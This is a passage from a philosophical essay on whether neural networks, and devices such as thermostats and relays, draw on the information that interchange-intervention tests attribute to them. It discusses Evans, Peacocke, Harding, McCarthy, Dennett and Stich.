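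Testing the map on new inputs is a better safeguard. Suppose a researcher builds her map without using the sentence "Fb". In the scrambled table, the other 99 units don't indicate which unit belongs to "Fb", so her map will fail when she tries to produce that sentence by a swap. In the network that stores a sum and a difference, the other sentences determine that the right state for "Fb" is (3, 1). This is also why the low score on unfamiliar names counts against the maps in the mango experiment.

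The map that exchanges digits would still pass a test on new sentences. A researcher could learn it from 99 sentences and apply it successfully to the remaining one, even if the rest of the network is a list. Success on new sentences shows that the encoding is regular, but not that the network uses that regularity.

Further learning gives more direct evidence of what the mechanism uses. Suppose "k" becomes a second name for John, with the number 11, and both versions of the digit network learn only that "Fk" means that John is bald. The version with a unit for John can learn this through one new connection, from 11 to that unit, and will then interpret "Gk" correctly too. The version with a list can add an entry for 111 ("Fk") and still have none for 211 ("Gk"). This is Evans's evidence from learning again. It doesn't define what it is to draw on information, because a speaker who never learns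 another word may still understand "Fa" by drawing on what "a" denotes.

### The limit that level 1.5 would justify

The renamed table and the parasite features both fail because the map supplies a connection that the network lacks, even though one map is non-linear and the other linear. The table cannot combine the name of one sentence with the predicate of another, and the language model has no path from the gender unit to the verb. A mechanism draws on the information about a name only if its own later steps respond to whatever the map counts as the name when it processes a sentence in the ordinary way.

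This restriction applies to what happens after the state, not to the mathematical form of the map. It would permit the non-linear map for the digit network with a unit for John, but reject the same map for the digit network with a list. It would also permit shared units, which Chalmers excludes by requiring separate regions. Linearity is then a useful rule of thumb for what the next layer can respond to, and we can check it by testing new inputs and new words.

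The researcher still has to decide what counts as one mechanism and what as ten, as she did with Schröder's proposal. But this is a question about the network's wiring, which she can investigate by changing connections. With an unrestricted map, she has nothing to investigate because she knows before the experiment that the network will pass.

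## Same structure, different information: what the internal states are about

A map can meet this restriction and still leave open what the network's states are about. In the small network with a unit for each person, every swap succeeds, and the later steps respond to what the map counts as the name. The articulated theory therefore describes the network's causal structure correctly, but so does a rival theory on which all twenty words have meanings other than those the articulated theory gives them.

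### Permuting the people

To construct the rival, list the ten people whom the names stand for, starting with John and Harry. Call the next person on the list a person's image, so that Harry is John's image, and let the last person's image be John. Everyone then has one image and is the image of one person. The permuted theory has axioms such as:

- "a" denotes the image of John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is the image of a bald person.

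The axioms for the other words change in the same way, and the rule of combination stays as it was. The truth condition of "Fa" now follows in four steps.

1. By the rule of combination, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F".
2. By the axiom for "a", that object is John's image, who is Harry. So "Fa" is true if and only if Harry satisfies "F".
3. By the axiom for "F", Harry satisfies "F" if and only if Harry is the image of a bald person.
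4. Harry is the image of John and of nobody else. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

The other 99 sentences also keep their truth conditions, because the change to the names and the change to the predicates cancel out. Each of the twenty word axioms still takes part in ten derivations. Ten people can be paired with images in 3,628,800 ways, and only one makes everybody their own image, so the articulated theory has 3,628,799 rivals of this kind. Quine and other philosophers used similar permutations to argue that no evidence settles what words refer to.

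No swap can distinguish the two theories. If we put the name from "Gb" into "Fa", the articulated theory predicts "Harry is bald". The permuted theory predicts that Harry's image is the image of a bald person, which is the case exactly when Harry is bald. The general reason is simple. Let r be the renaming that turns "John" into "John's image" and "bald" into "image of a bald person" throughout the high-level model. If the original model satisfies the condition for causal abstraction, then

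r(τ(Run(net, x))) = r(Run(model, ω(x))),

and the right-hand side is just what the renamed model predicts. Revising an axiom doesn't help either. When a researcher moves the connection of "a" from John's unit to Harry's, "a" comes to denote Harry on one theory and Harry's image on the other, and the same ten sentences change in the same way.

The renamed look-up table passed because its map grouped states that the network treated as unrelated. Here both theories group the network's states in the same way and differ only in what each group is about. But if "a" denotes John, it doesn't denote Harry, so the two theories state incompatible information.

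Whether "John is bald" and "Harry is the image of a bald person" are different outputs depends on how finely we describe outputs. They are the same if an output is only a condition under which a sentence is true, but different if it is a thought with a part that is about John. Evans's speaker can think about John, so her judgements are plausibly thoughts of this kind. But labelling an output unit "John is bald" doesn't give the network such a thought, just as the labels on the clerk's trays didn't give her thoughts about John. So the label doesn't show that the network's output is "John is bald" rather than "Harry is the image of a bald person".

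An experiment with real models shows that an activation pattern can carry its effect into a second model without carrying its content. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The pattern reliably shifted Phi-3's output towards the region associated with the original input, but when Phi-3 wrote freely, the content of its text diverged from that of the source. The researchers therefore claim only to have transferred a vehicle, the physical carrier of a representation.

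### One brain state, many grammars

Balcarras uses a related construction against a view he finds in Chomsky, that the grammar a speaker cognizes determines what her expressions mean, how they are built and how they sound. He argues that this view cannot be true if cognizing a grammar is just being in a state with a certain causal role.

For Evans's language, the construction uses two relations. A speaker is N-related to the articulated theory if her brain is organised in whatever way cognizing that theory requires, and she is N*-related to the permuted theory whenever she is N-related to the articulated one. N* only pairs the same brain state with a different theory. If the role of cognizing a theory is to make a speaker give each sentence the meaning the theory assigns it, her state plays that role for both theories, so she cognizes both.

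One repair is to make the role cover single words as well. Balcarras responds by choosing a rival grammar that agrees with the correct one about every expression anyone could use. Such a grammar, which the philosopher David Lewis called "bent", might match English for expressions of up to 100,000 words but give a longer description beginning "the swan boat race trophy case" the same meaning as "the cat". No speaker would interpret the description that way, but speakers couldn't interpret a noun of 300 trillion words either, and linguists don't count that against the ordinary grammar.

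The comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary grammar. Linguists ignore failures with very long expressions because they assume that the same mechanism would succeed with more time and memory. With more memory, an ordinary speaker would presumably give the long description its ordinary meaning, not "the cat", so linguists can excuse such failures under the ordinary grammar but not under the other one.

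A defender of Chomsky could also require the brain's causal organisation to match the grammar's derivations, which would exclude bent grammars that need an extra rule. Balcarras replies that some grammars have the same derivational structure and differ only in their lexicon, the stock of words and their properties, so a system organised like one of them is organised like all of them. Chalmers accepts a similar result for computation in general, but a Chomskyan doesn't want the grammar in someone's head to depend on an observer's interests.

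Most swaps of this kind are easy to exclude. A lexicon with different sounds generates sentences that the speaker doesn't use, and one with different meanings usually gives her sentences the wrong truth conditions. Causal abstraction rules out both because it requires behavioural conformity. The permuted theory meets this requirement only because its changes cancel out.

Balcarras gives a harder case, an imaginary speaker called Floyd whose brain actually contains a bent rule. For Floyd, every definite description of 100,000 words or more means the same as "the cat". Another grammar has the same derivational structure but gives all these descriptions the meaning of "the mouse". The two grammars give the same meaning to every expression Floyd can use, and his brain has the right structure for both.

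### What is a "suitable state"?

Peacocke could reply that Floyd has a mechanism that can take him from a state with the content that a description is that long to a state with the content that the description means the cat. Floyd has no mechanism that leads to the content about the mouse. This is Peacocke's version of the mirror constraint, and it seems to give the right answer about Floyd.

Balcarras asks what kind of state has these contents. If the states are beliefs, the requirement is false. He imagines a student in a phonology class who learns some axioms of the grammar she already cognizes. She comes to believe them, but this doesn't cause her to believe everything that follows from them. If instead a causal role makes a state suitable, as Balcarras takes Peacocke to hold, the construction applies again. Let S be the relation between a speaker and the contents of her suitable states.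 We can define S* so that Floyd is S*-related to "it means the mouse" whenever he is S-related to "it means the cat". N* and S* then satisfy the mirror constraint just as well as N and S do.

The argument about beliefs is sound, but it doesn't apply to Peacocke, who never said that the states were beliefs. The argument about causal roles is weaker than it looks. Balcarras doesn't construct S* for the whole role that Peacocke describes, and writes only that we will "no doubt" be able to find such a relation. Peacocke's connection condition links a state about a person to the ability to think about that person. If S* assigns Harry to an articulated speaker's state for "a", that state should be linked to her ability to think about Harry, but it is linked to her ability to think about John. To save S*, we would have to reinterpret her thoughts too, so that whenever she seems to think about John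 she is really thinking about Harry.

This check is unavailable in Floyd's case only because his rule never operates. If an experimenter could trigger the rule with a short description, she might find out whether Floyd then thinks of a cat or a mouse.

The dilemma therefore shows only that a causal role can't fix a state's content if everything in the role is open to reinterpretation. A role may still fix content when some of the things in it already have content. We normally assume that people have thoughts with content, such as thoughts about John, but a researcher can't assume that a network's internal states have content.

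### Are some interpretations more natural?

Another reply is that the rival interpretations are too artificial to be correct. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they better mark real divisions in the world. Being bald, for example, is more natural than coming after a bald person on a list of ten. We could then say that the most natural grammar that fits a speaker determines her language.

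Balcarras objects that nobody has said how to measure the naturalness of a syntax, and that a speaker's language would depend partly on theorists' standards instead of her psychology. He adds that Floyd could never count as having a bent language, because a more natural grammar would always be preferred, even if scientists found the bent rule in his brain. This last objection is serious, but we could still use naturalness only to choose between interpretations that fit the evidence about the mechanism equally well.

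We could instead compare how natural the relations between brains and grammars are. Balcarras uses invented scores to argue that the most natural relation might lead to a bent grammar. Suppose the relation N scores 0.3, while the chemical property that underlies it scores 0.5 because chemistry is more fundamental. We can define a relation that links a speaker to a bent grammar whenever she has the chemical property. This relation loses 0.1 for the artificial pairing, so it scores 0.4, which is still higher than N. But we can just as easily link the speaker to the correct grammar whenever she has the chemical property. That relation needs no artificial pairing, so it should keep the full 0.5 and score highest.

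Naturalness can thus plausibly exclude all 3,628,799 permutations, if one accepts that there is an objective ranking of properties. It is less useful when both candidates are natural. For example, an internal state that responds to plural nouns could be about the form of the noun or about there being several things. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities better than a ranking can, by using the word "scissors", which is plural in form but can stand for a single object.

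Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention naturalness and an independent theory of content as possible ways to exclude contrived implementations. They point out that neither comes from a purely interventionist account of explanation, which requires only control and prediction.

### Fixing what the inputs and outputs mean

In their own account of representation, Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have content. They imagine a three-year-old doing the task with two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces. If the child has an internal state that registers whether the faces match, and uses it together with a similar state for the shapes, that state's role in the process can give it the content that the faces have the same expression. A group of units in a network can acquire content in the same way, from the high-level variable it corresponds to.

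This adds a lot to an interchange result. Suppose the outputs of the network for Evans's language are thoughts about particular people. The permuted theory then needs the fourth step of its derivation, from "Harry is the image of a bald person" to "John is bald". All 100 derivations use the list of images at this step, so the mirror constraint requires a common factor for the list, and altering that factor should change how the network interprets all 100 sentences. The network with person units has no such factor. An intervention can therefore count against the permuted theory if the outputs have content of the finer kind.

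Swaps inside the network can't show whom its internal states are about. A researcher could connect the network to a second task, in which it reads a sentence and chooses a photograph of the person the sentence is about. After "Fa" it should choose John's photograph, and if the state for the name is replaced with the one from "Gb", it should choose Harry's. A defender of the permuted theory could still say that the original state was about Harry, but she would have to explain why a state about Harry leads the network to choose John's photograph.

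Fixing only the inputs would not be enough, because the name state for "a" also follows a letter, and the letter is not John. This matters less for grammars of form. If we swap the labels "singular" and "plural" throughout a grammar of English, we get the same two classes of nouns and verbs under different names. The information that *key* goes with *is* stays the same whichever label we use. But John and Harry are different people whatever we call them. So it is easier to establish that a network draws on a rule of agreement than that it draws on what a name denotes.

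Geiger, Harding and Icard extend their account to systems that fit an algorithm only under a complicated map. In some of these systems, no set of activations carries the relevant content. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle is then an operation that puts the system into the state of representing that content. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with level 1.5, because a mechanism can't draw on an operation that only a researcher performs. They also concede that causal role alone is not enough to explain how a system generalises.

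### The function of carrying information

A tree's rings correlate with its age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of it. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan therefore tied content to function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on such views, a state represents what it has the function of indicating or of enabling the system to respond to. In the classic versions, a state has this function because earlier states of the same kind were useful for doing the same thing.

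This gives a reason to reject the permuted theory. If a speaker learned "a" from people who were talking about John, then John's appearance and actions helped to form and correct her state, while the fact that Harry was next on a list did not. An explanation of why she has the state will mention John, even though a statement about Harry could be true in exactly the same circumstances.

The drawback is that content depends on history. Two networks could have identical weights even if one was trained on Evans's language and the other was assembled by accident. They would give the same results in every swap, but on a strict version of the theory only the trained network's states would have content. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Nicholas Shea softens the consequence by allowing learning as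 well as natural selection to stabilise a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on this idea to argue that a system without an evolutionary past can acquire content once it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

A language model's training is a history of this kind. Its feedback concerns which word comes next, so it most directly supports functions involving text, such as tracking a subject's grammatical number. It is less clear that predicting text alone could give a state the function of tracking John.

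To test a claim about function, a researcher has to examine how a state arose. She could train a second network on the same text, altered so that verb forms don't depend on their subjects. If the state for subject number appears only in the first network, its usefulness for agreement probably explains why it arose. An interchange intervention on the finished network can't provide this evidence, because it shows only what the state does now.

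History cannot replace the intervention either. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that theories of function explain which content a state has, but presuppose a system that already makes organised use of it. Interchange interventions can reveal that use. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is compatible with using interventions to reveal the use and theories of function to explain the content. It argues that a system implements a computation because of its own causal organisation, not an observer's labelling, but leaves open whether its environment and functions also matter.

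### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns several of these ideas into tests for language models. For her, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

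"Information" here does mean the engineering measure. If Z is the property and h the pattern of activity, the information that each carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is what remains once one knows the activity. Harding tests for it with a probe. In Evans's language, if all sentences are equally common, there are ten equally likely people and the uncertainty is about 3.32 bits. The name units remove all of it. But they also carry 3.32 bits about who the person's image is, so this measure can't distinguish John from Harry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about the arrangement of internal states, which may be similar in two models that are not sensitive to the same property.

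To show that a model uses information, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model continues "the man with the children" with *is* at 99% and *are* at 1%. If the model uses information about grammatical number, removing it should move both probabilities towards 50%. A shift to *was* at 99% and *were* at 1% would not be evidence that the model had used it.

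Interchange interventions already show this kind of use, since they replace a state and test for a specific effect. Harding also requires the intervention to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, a requirement researchers often neglect. A model might use one pattern of activity both for the number of each noun and for which noun is the subject. Someone who alters the pattern to change the number could also disrupt the information about which noun is the subject, and then wrongly attribute the effect to number. Probes trained on the other properties can help detect this.

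Misrepresentation is the most interesting addition, because a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to be about something. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents *waltzes* as a verb. She changes only the information about that word, from verb to noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, she has evidence that its internal state misrepresented the word. Millière and Buckner describe a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations related to agreement, then improved the model's agreement by altering them.

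Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion because a system can fail with a correct representation and succeed with an incorrect one. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. This is a good reason not to infer an error in a state directly from an error in the output. But the second map is wrong about the other streets, so the example relies on the possibility of misrepresentation.

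Yetman also thinks that Harding ties representation too closely to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. A useful extension of the swapping experiment would therefore be to find the name state while the network gives truth conditions, and then insert it while the network does something else, such as composing a sentence about one of the ten people. Success would also be evidence that the network meets Peacocke's requirement that the same state serve both understanding and speech.

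### When is a state wrong?

None of Harding's criteria by itself excludes the permuted theory. If noise makes the network for Evans's language process "Fa" as if it contained "b", the name state is wrong on both theories, and the same correction repairs it. Harding deliberately does not address how a model's states come to be about the world. Her main examples concern properties of the text, and she lets the researcher stipulate the task.

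Even with properties of the text, it can be hard to say whether a state is wrong. Suppose a state in a language model matches the number of the subject in every sentence researchers have tried and determines the form of the verb. They then try "Beside the cabinets", where the continuation should be "is the key". The state is plural and the model prefers *are*. Perhaps the state misrepresents the number of the subject. But perhaps it correctly represents the number of the first noun, and the model relies on a poor rule. Switching the state to singular produces *is* in either case. Harding's demand to leave other information alone doesn't settle which reading is right, because if a single state carries both numbers, researchers can't change one without changing the other.

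Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the general form of this problem. If a high-level model fits a network perfectly, including its mistakes, then under that model the network misrepresents nothing. So we can call an output the result of a misrepresentation only if we give priority to a less accurate model. One reason to do so is simplicity. Another, they suggest, is that the larger system may treat the output as an error and tend to correct it.

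A researcher can look for that tendency by continuing to train the model on ordinary text that includes many sentences like the one about the key and the cabinets, and recording what happens to the state. If the same state comes to follow the subject, this favours the view that its function was to carry the subject's number and that it was wrong about the cabinets. If it continues to follow the first noun while the model learns to rely on a different state, it was probably about the first noun all along.

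## Thermostats, relays and other simple devices that pass

The look-up table passed only under a contrived map, and the permuted theory fitted only because its changes cancelled out. A household thermostat, by contrast, passes an interchange test of the rule its makers intended, under the most obvious map. Yet few people would say that it draws on information about heating as a speaker may draw on information about words.

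### Two devices

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals joined back to back. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room is colder than the temperature on the dial (the set point), the strip touches a contact, which closes a switch and turns on the heating. Turning the dial moves the contact.

The rule is "if the room is colder than the set point, heat". A high-level model of it has four variables: *Room*, *Set point*, *Reading* and *Heating*. *Reading* copies *Room*, and *Heating* is on whenever *Reading* is below *Set point*. The map pairs *Reading* with the position of the strip. With the dial at 20 degrees, a swap goes as follows:

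1. Put the thermostat in a room at 25 degrees and record the position of the strip, which is clear of the contact.
2. Move the thermostat to a room at 15 degrees, but clamp the strip in the recorded position.
3. The switch stays open, so the heating stays off in the cold room.
4. The model predicts this, because a *Reading* of 25 is not below a *Set point* of 20.

The reverse swap turns the heating on in the warm room. Suppose we test ten rooms, at 10.5, 11.5 and so on up to 19.5 degrees, with ten dial settings from 11 to 20. That makes 100 situations, as many as Evans's language has sentences, and 10,000 swaps of the strip's position. The rule predicts every result. If the strip had no effect on the heating, the rule would still predict 67% of the results correctly, a high score only because there are just two possible outputs.

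The thermostat also passes Davies's test of revision. Moving the contact to the other side of the strip makes the heating come on when the room is warmer than the set point, so one alteration reverses all 100 responses. A thermostat with a separate instruction for each situation would need 100 alterations.

The other device is a relay, a switch in which an electromagnet pulls an arm from one contact to another. A person looks at the subject of a sentence and sets a knob to "singular" or "plural". On "singular", no current flows through the electromagnet, and the arm rests against a contact that lights a lamp marked *is*. On "plural", the electromagnet pulls the arm to the other contact, which lights a lamp marked *are*. The knob corresponds to *Subject* in the high-level model, the arm to *Number* and the lamps to *Verb*.

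Two possible bases and two possible sources give four swaps. Two of them change nothing, because base and source are the same. In the other two, *are* lights up if the knob is on "singular" and an experimenter pushes the arm to its plural position, and *is* lights up if the knob is on "plural" and she holds the arm in its singular position. The agreement rule predicts all four results, and the later part of the relay does respond to the state mapped to number.

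### Carrying information and following a rule

One might conclude from these results that a state of the device carries information about temperature or number, and also that the device draws on the rule itself, but either conclusion can be true without the other.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. The strip still bends with the temperature, so its position carries information about the room, but the device no longer does anything that the rule describes. The relay can show the reverse. If a child plays with the knob with no sentence involved, the arm carries no information about any sentence's subject. All four swaps still come out as the agreement rule predicts, since they test only what happens between the knob and the lamps.

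Suppose someone could replace the Earth's speed around the Sun, about 29.8 kilometres per second, with that of Mars, about 24.1. If we treat both orbits as circles, Newton's laws predict that the Earth would fall into an ellipse that reaches well inside the orbit of Venus, with a year of about 234 days. The laws also predict the result of every other swap of speeds. So a planet's causes are organised as the laws of motion describe, but nobody infers that the planet draws on the information that gravity weakens with distance. De Sousa (1991) remarks in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* that if conforming to a physical law were knowing it, a falling stone would have to know calculus.

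Jerry Fodor used planets to draw this contrast in 1975. He held that when an organism follows a rule, a representation of the rule helps cause its behavior, whereas no representation of the laws of motion helps move a planet.

A thermostat also differs from a planet in a way that doesn't depend on representing rules. A planet's speed isn't about anything, and it makes no sense to call it mistaken. A thermostat above a radiator seems to be mistaken about the room, especially if content depends on function, because its makers put the strip there to track the room's temperature. This is a reason to say that the strip's position carries information in a sense in which the planet's speed does not.

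But this doesn't settle whether the thermostat draws on its rule. Peacocke's clause for rules that license a transition makes the question harder to avoid, because it doesn't require a separate state that contains the rule. If the strip's position has the content that the room is cold, and the closing of the switch counts as a command to heat, the wire between them may be enough to satisfy the clause. Anyone who finds this absurd has to deny that the states have such contents or add a further requirement. A good requirement should exclude the relay without excluding human speakers. A pocket calculator is a useful intermediate case, because it is far more complicated than a relay but has no more understanding of what it does.

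### Accepting the result

McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that the temperature is fine) and one goal, a comfortable room. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

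McCarthy's criteria rule out some ascriptions of belief. Beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change in a sensible way and help explain the machine's behaviour as a means to its goals. An ascription with fewer beliefs is better if it explains as much, which is why he ascribes none to stones. Complexity is not the test, and he found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars although they are more complicated than thermostats.

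McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat. But the three beliefs apply to all thermostats, however they measure temperature. Talk of beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, McCarthy considered whether one thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the rooms were too cold or another "believed" that the water was too cold. In fact a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

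On this view the relay has a minimal belief about number, and the calculator and the human speaker have more beliefs of the same kind. However, McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat a goal and beliefs about the temperature, not a belief that one should heat a cold room. He also denies that it understands the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the machine. The dispute between the listiform and articulated theories is about whether a speaker's state has a part for John that recurs when she hears another sentence. The thermostat's beliefs have no such parts, so one can accept that it has beliefs without saying that a device draws on the axioms of the articulated theory.

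The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a view close to McCarthy's but explains better what simple devices lack. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting behaviour. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is simply a system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions.

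This test seems to admit every object. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The strategy correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit. The strategy adds little for the relay either, since anyone who has seen the wiring can predict which lamps will light.

A sufficiently clever physicist might also predict people without mentioning beliefs, but Dennett argues that the physicist would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market would have reacted the same way. A single relay, by contrast, switches through one movement of one arm.

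Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. One of them, that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer, is nearly the rule itself. But he then withdraws most of their content, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can therefore ascribe to it only something like "if A is too F, do K".

Dennett imagines a more elaborate thermostat that can see occupants shivering, hear complaints and use geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It can also choose its fuel and find the cheapest dealer. The more connections it has, the fewer other jobs it could do without being reorganised, and so the fewer things its states could be about.

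The relay is at the bottom of this scale. With new labels on the knob and lamps, it could show whether a lavatory is free. On Dennett's position, we can therefore accept that the relay has a minimal form of belief but deny that it draws on the information that verbs agree with their subjects, because that belief is too unspecific to be about verbs.

### More than one axiom

Another response is to require many axioms that work together. This would exclude a single relay, and for a good reason. Level 1.5 was supposed to distinguish a mechanism that uses a theory from one that stores a list. A relay's list of responses has two entries, one for singular and one for plural, and so does the most natural statement of its rule, so in this case there is no difference between using the theory and storing the list.

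The calculator meets the requirement easily. Suppose it adds 21 and 35 column by column and gets 56. If we replace its "nothing to carry" state with the "carry one" state it has when adding 27 and 35, it shows 66. The same carrying circuit contributes to a vast number of other sums. A human speaker meets the requirement too, since any grammar of English has many rules that combine.

But relays can also meet it. Twenty relays, one for each word of Evans's language, could control 100 lamps, one for each truth condition. Each relay has ten contacts, and current reaches a lamp only through one contact for a name and one for a predicate. Switching on the relays for "a" and "F" lights only the lamp for "John is bald". This board conforms causally to the articulated theory and passes every test that swaps names or predicates. If one relay has nothing to do with John, it is hard to see why twenty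 would. A whole can have abilities that its parts lack, as a brain can understand English though no single cell does, but the number of parts alone doesn't explain how the understanding comes about.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that even if the difference is one of degree, some things can be too low to be on the scale at all. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", on which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this unites cases that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a link between one stimulus and one movement explains this completely. But suppose the animal gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells. If the cases have in common only that the animal could get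 food, we have a reason to say that it wants food and thinks it can get some.

Bennett, writing about animal behaviour, uses the condition to exclude thermostats. It also shows how the relay differs from a speaker. Plural subjects include "the keys", "they", "Ann and Bob" and "the scissors", which have no sound or sequence of letters in common. A speaker who follows all of them with *are* is responding to something we can describe as a single property only in grammatical terms. The relay receives the same electric current for every plural, because the person at the knob has already sorted the subjects.

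The calculator is harder to classify. The key sequences for 7 + 8, 9 + 6 and 20 − 5 all lead to 15, and their shared value unites them. But a single circuit diagram explains all three results, so perhaps we don't need to mention numbers. A full account of the brain might be a circuit diagram for speakers, though, and few people would conclude that speakers have no beliefs. Bennett would answer that such a diagram wouldn't show what the cases have in common. The calculator's diagram may not show this either, in which case the unity condition excludes the relay but not every mindless device.

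### Connections with thought and speech

Peacocke requires informational states to connect with a subject's concepts, perception and speech, which excludes both machines more directly. The relay doesn't recognise words and has no thoughts for its arm to affect. The calculator can display 62 but cannot use its state to count 62 sheep or notice that one is missing. A human speaker has these connections, so the requirement gives the expected result in all three cases.

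Peacocke's requirement could exclude too much, however, depending on which concepts it demands. Ordinary speakers have the concept that goes with the word "man", but they may lack the concepts that linguists use to state a rule of agreement, such as *grammatical subject*. Boucher and Gold (2002), in *A computational approach to linguistic knowledge*, quote the philosopher Stephen Stich's remark that some competent speakers could never come to understand the propositions of linguistic theory. Evans also denied that speakers need the concepts we use to specify their tacit knowledge. If the requirement demanded those concepts, it would exclude most human grammar along with the relay.

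For rules of form, the requirement must therefore rely on recognition, production and a general grasp of predication. An engineer could supply much of this by connecting the relay to a microphone, a program that sorts subjects by number and a loudspeaker that pronounces the verb. She could also use the same relay arm to check sentences the machine hears. The machine would still not understand what it is to say something about something, and that understanding is the hardest of the connections to test for.

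One can avoid the problem by restricting the theory to people. The functional theory of grammar that Balcarras examines applies only to normal adult human native speakers, and Balcarras adds that a Martian might speak a language without cognizing a grammar at all. This restriction excludes relays, but it doesn't explain why a relay's state should differ from a speaker's, and it would exclude any other machine without explanation too.

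### States that explain knowledge

Evans's account suggests that the states must explain a speaker's judgements about whole sentences. The speaker's knowledge about a whole sentence is knowledge in the ordinary sense. As Wright observes, a person can express such knowledge in many ways, including by lying, agreeing or keeping silent.

Under Heal's (1994) version of the mirror constraint, which suits this requirement, the elements that correspond to the axioms must take a person from explicit premises to explicit conclusions. The evidence lies in her explicit beliefs, such as which ones she gives up together. The relay fails because it connects a knob to a lamp, not one belief to another. The calculator fails because its circuits are not inside its user, even though she may learn from it that 27 and 35 make 62.

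This requirement applies to what the tacit states help to produce. The tacit states themselves need not be ordinary knowledge or belief, and Evans explained why with the example of a rat that avoids a food after being sick from it. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to the fact that it avoids the food because the food made it sick. A person who believes that something is poisonous, however, can avoid it, keep it from her family, give it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants.

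Tacit knowledge of an axiom is more like the state of the rat. Such knowledge serves only to produce and understand sentences, and Evans held that it cannot combine with the speaker's other beliefs to give her new ones. Wright asks what desire could lead a speaker to use an axiom for anything else, and finds no answer. We can at least imagine a desire that would lead the rat to use its state differently. If the rat began to move the poison to a rival's feeding place and put some in the experimenter's tea, we would start to take seriously the idea that it has beliefs.

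One might object that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright replies that this knowledge would still affect a person's behaviour differently if their other beliefs and desires changed. A reader could use the plot to impress a teacher or spoil the ending for a friend.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that English has the rule, she will probably infer that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in whatever mechanism she uses to understand English, she won't draw this conclusion. Stich calls such stored states subdoxastic. They help to cause beliefs, but unlike beliefs, they are closed to consciousness and largely isolated from other inferences.

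The difference also appears outside language. Stich describes experiments in which men found a woman more attractive in a photograph with enlarged pupils but usually couldn't say what had changed. Some state in them must have registered the size of the pupils. Yet a man who noticed that her earlobes were also larger probably wouldn't infer that several features of her face had grown.

So a test that demanded conscious access or a variety of uses would exclude the relay and the calculator, but it would also exclude human grammar. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge isn't a form of knowledge, since it has no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. This is a fair objection to the term "tacit knowledge", but it doesn't refute Peacocke, because a mechanism can draw on information to produce someone's knowledge even if the person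 doesn't know that information.

Stich's view of representation makes it harder to draw a sharp line. He suggests that a state represents the information that *p* to the extent that it resembles the belief that *p* in its causes, its effects or the inferences it takes part in. He sets no minimum, and how much resemblance is enough depends on the project. The relay's arm leads to *are*, as the belief that a subject is plural does, so someone who accepts Stich's view can say that the arm represents number very slightly. To exclude the arm altogether, she needs to require that a representing state's effects include someone's knowledge.

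### Rules that something represents

Fodor's contrast with planets suggests that the rule itself must be represented. The relay then fails, because it contains an arm, a magnet and wires, but no statement that verbs agree with their subjects. A calculator with a fixed adding circuit fails for the same reason. In Devitt's terms, both embody their rules without representing them.

De Sousa quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins's comparison to a cook who follows a recipe that is not written down in her head or anywhere else. He also borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer that becomes very slow when about 35 people use it. The number 35 describes how the computer works, but it is not stored in memory where the programmer could find it and raise it to 60.

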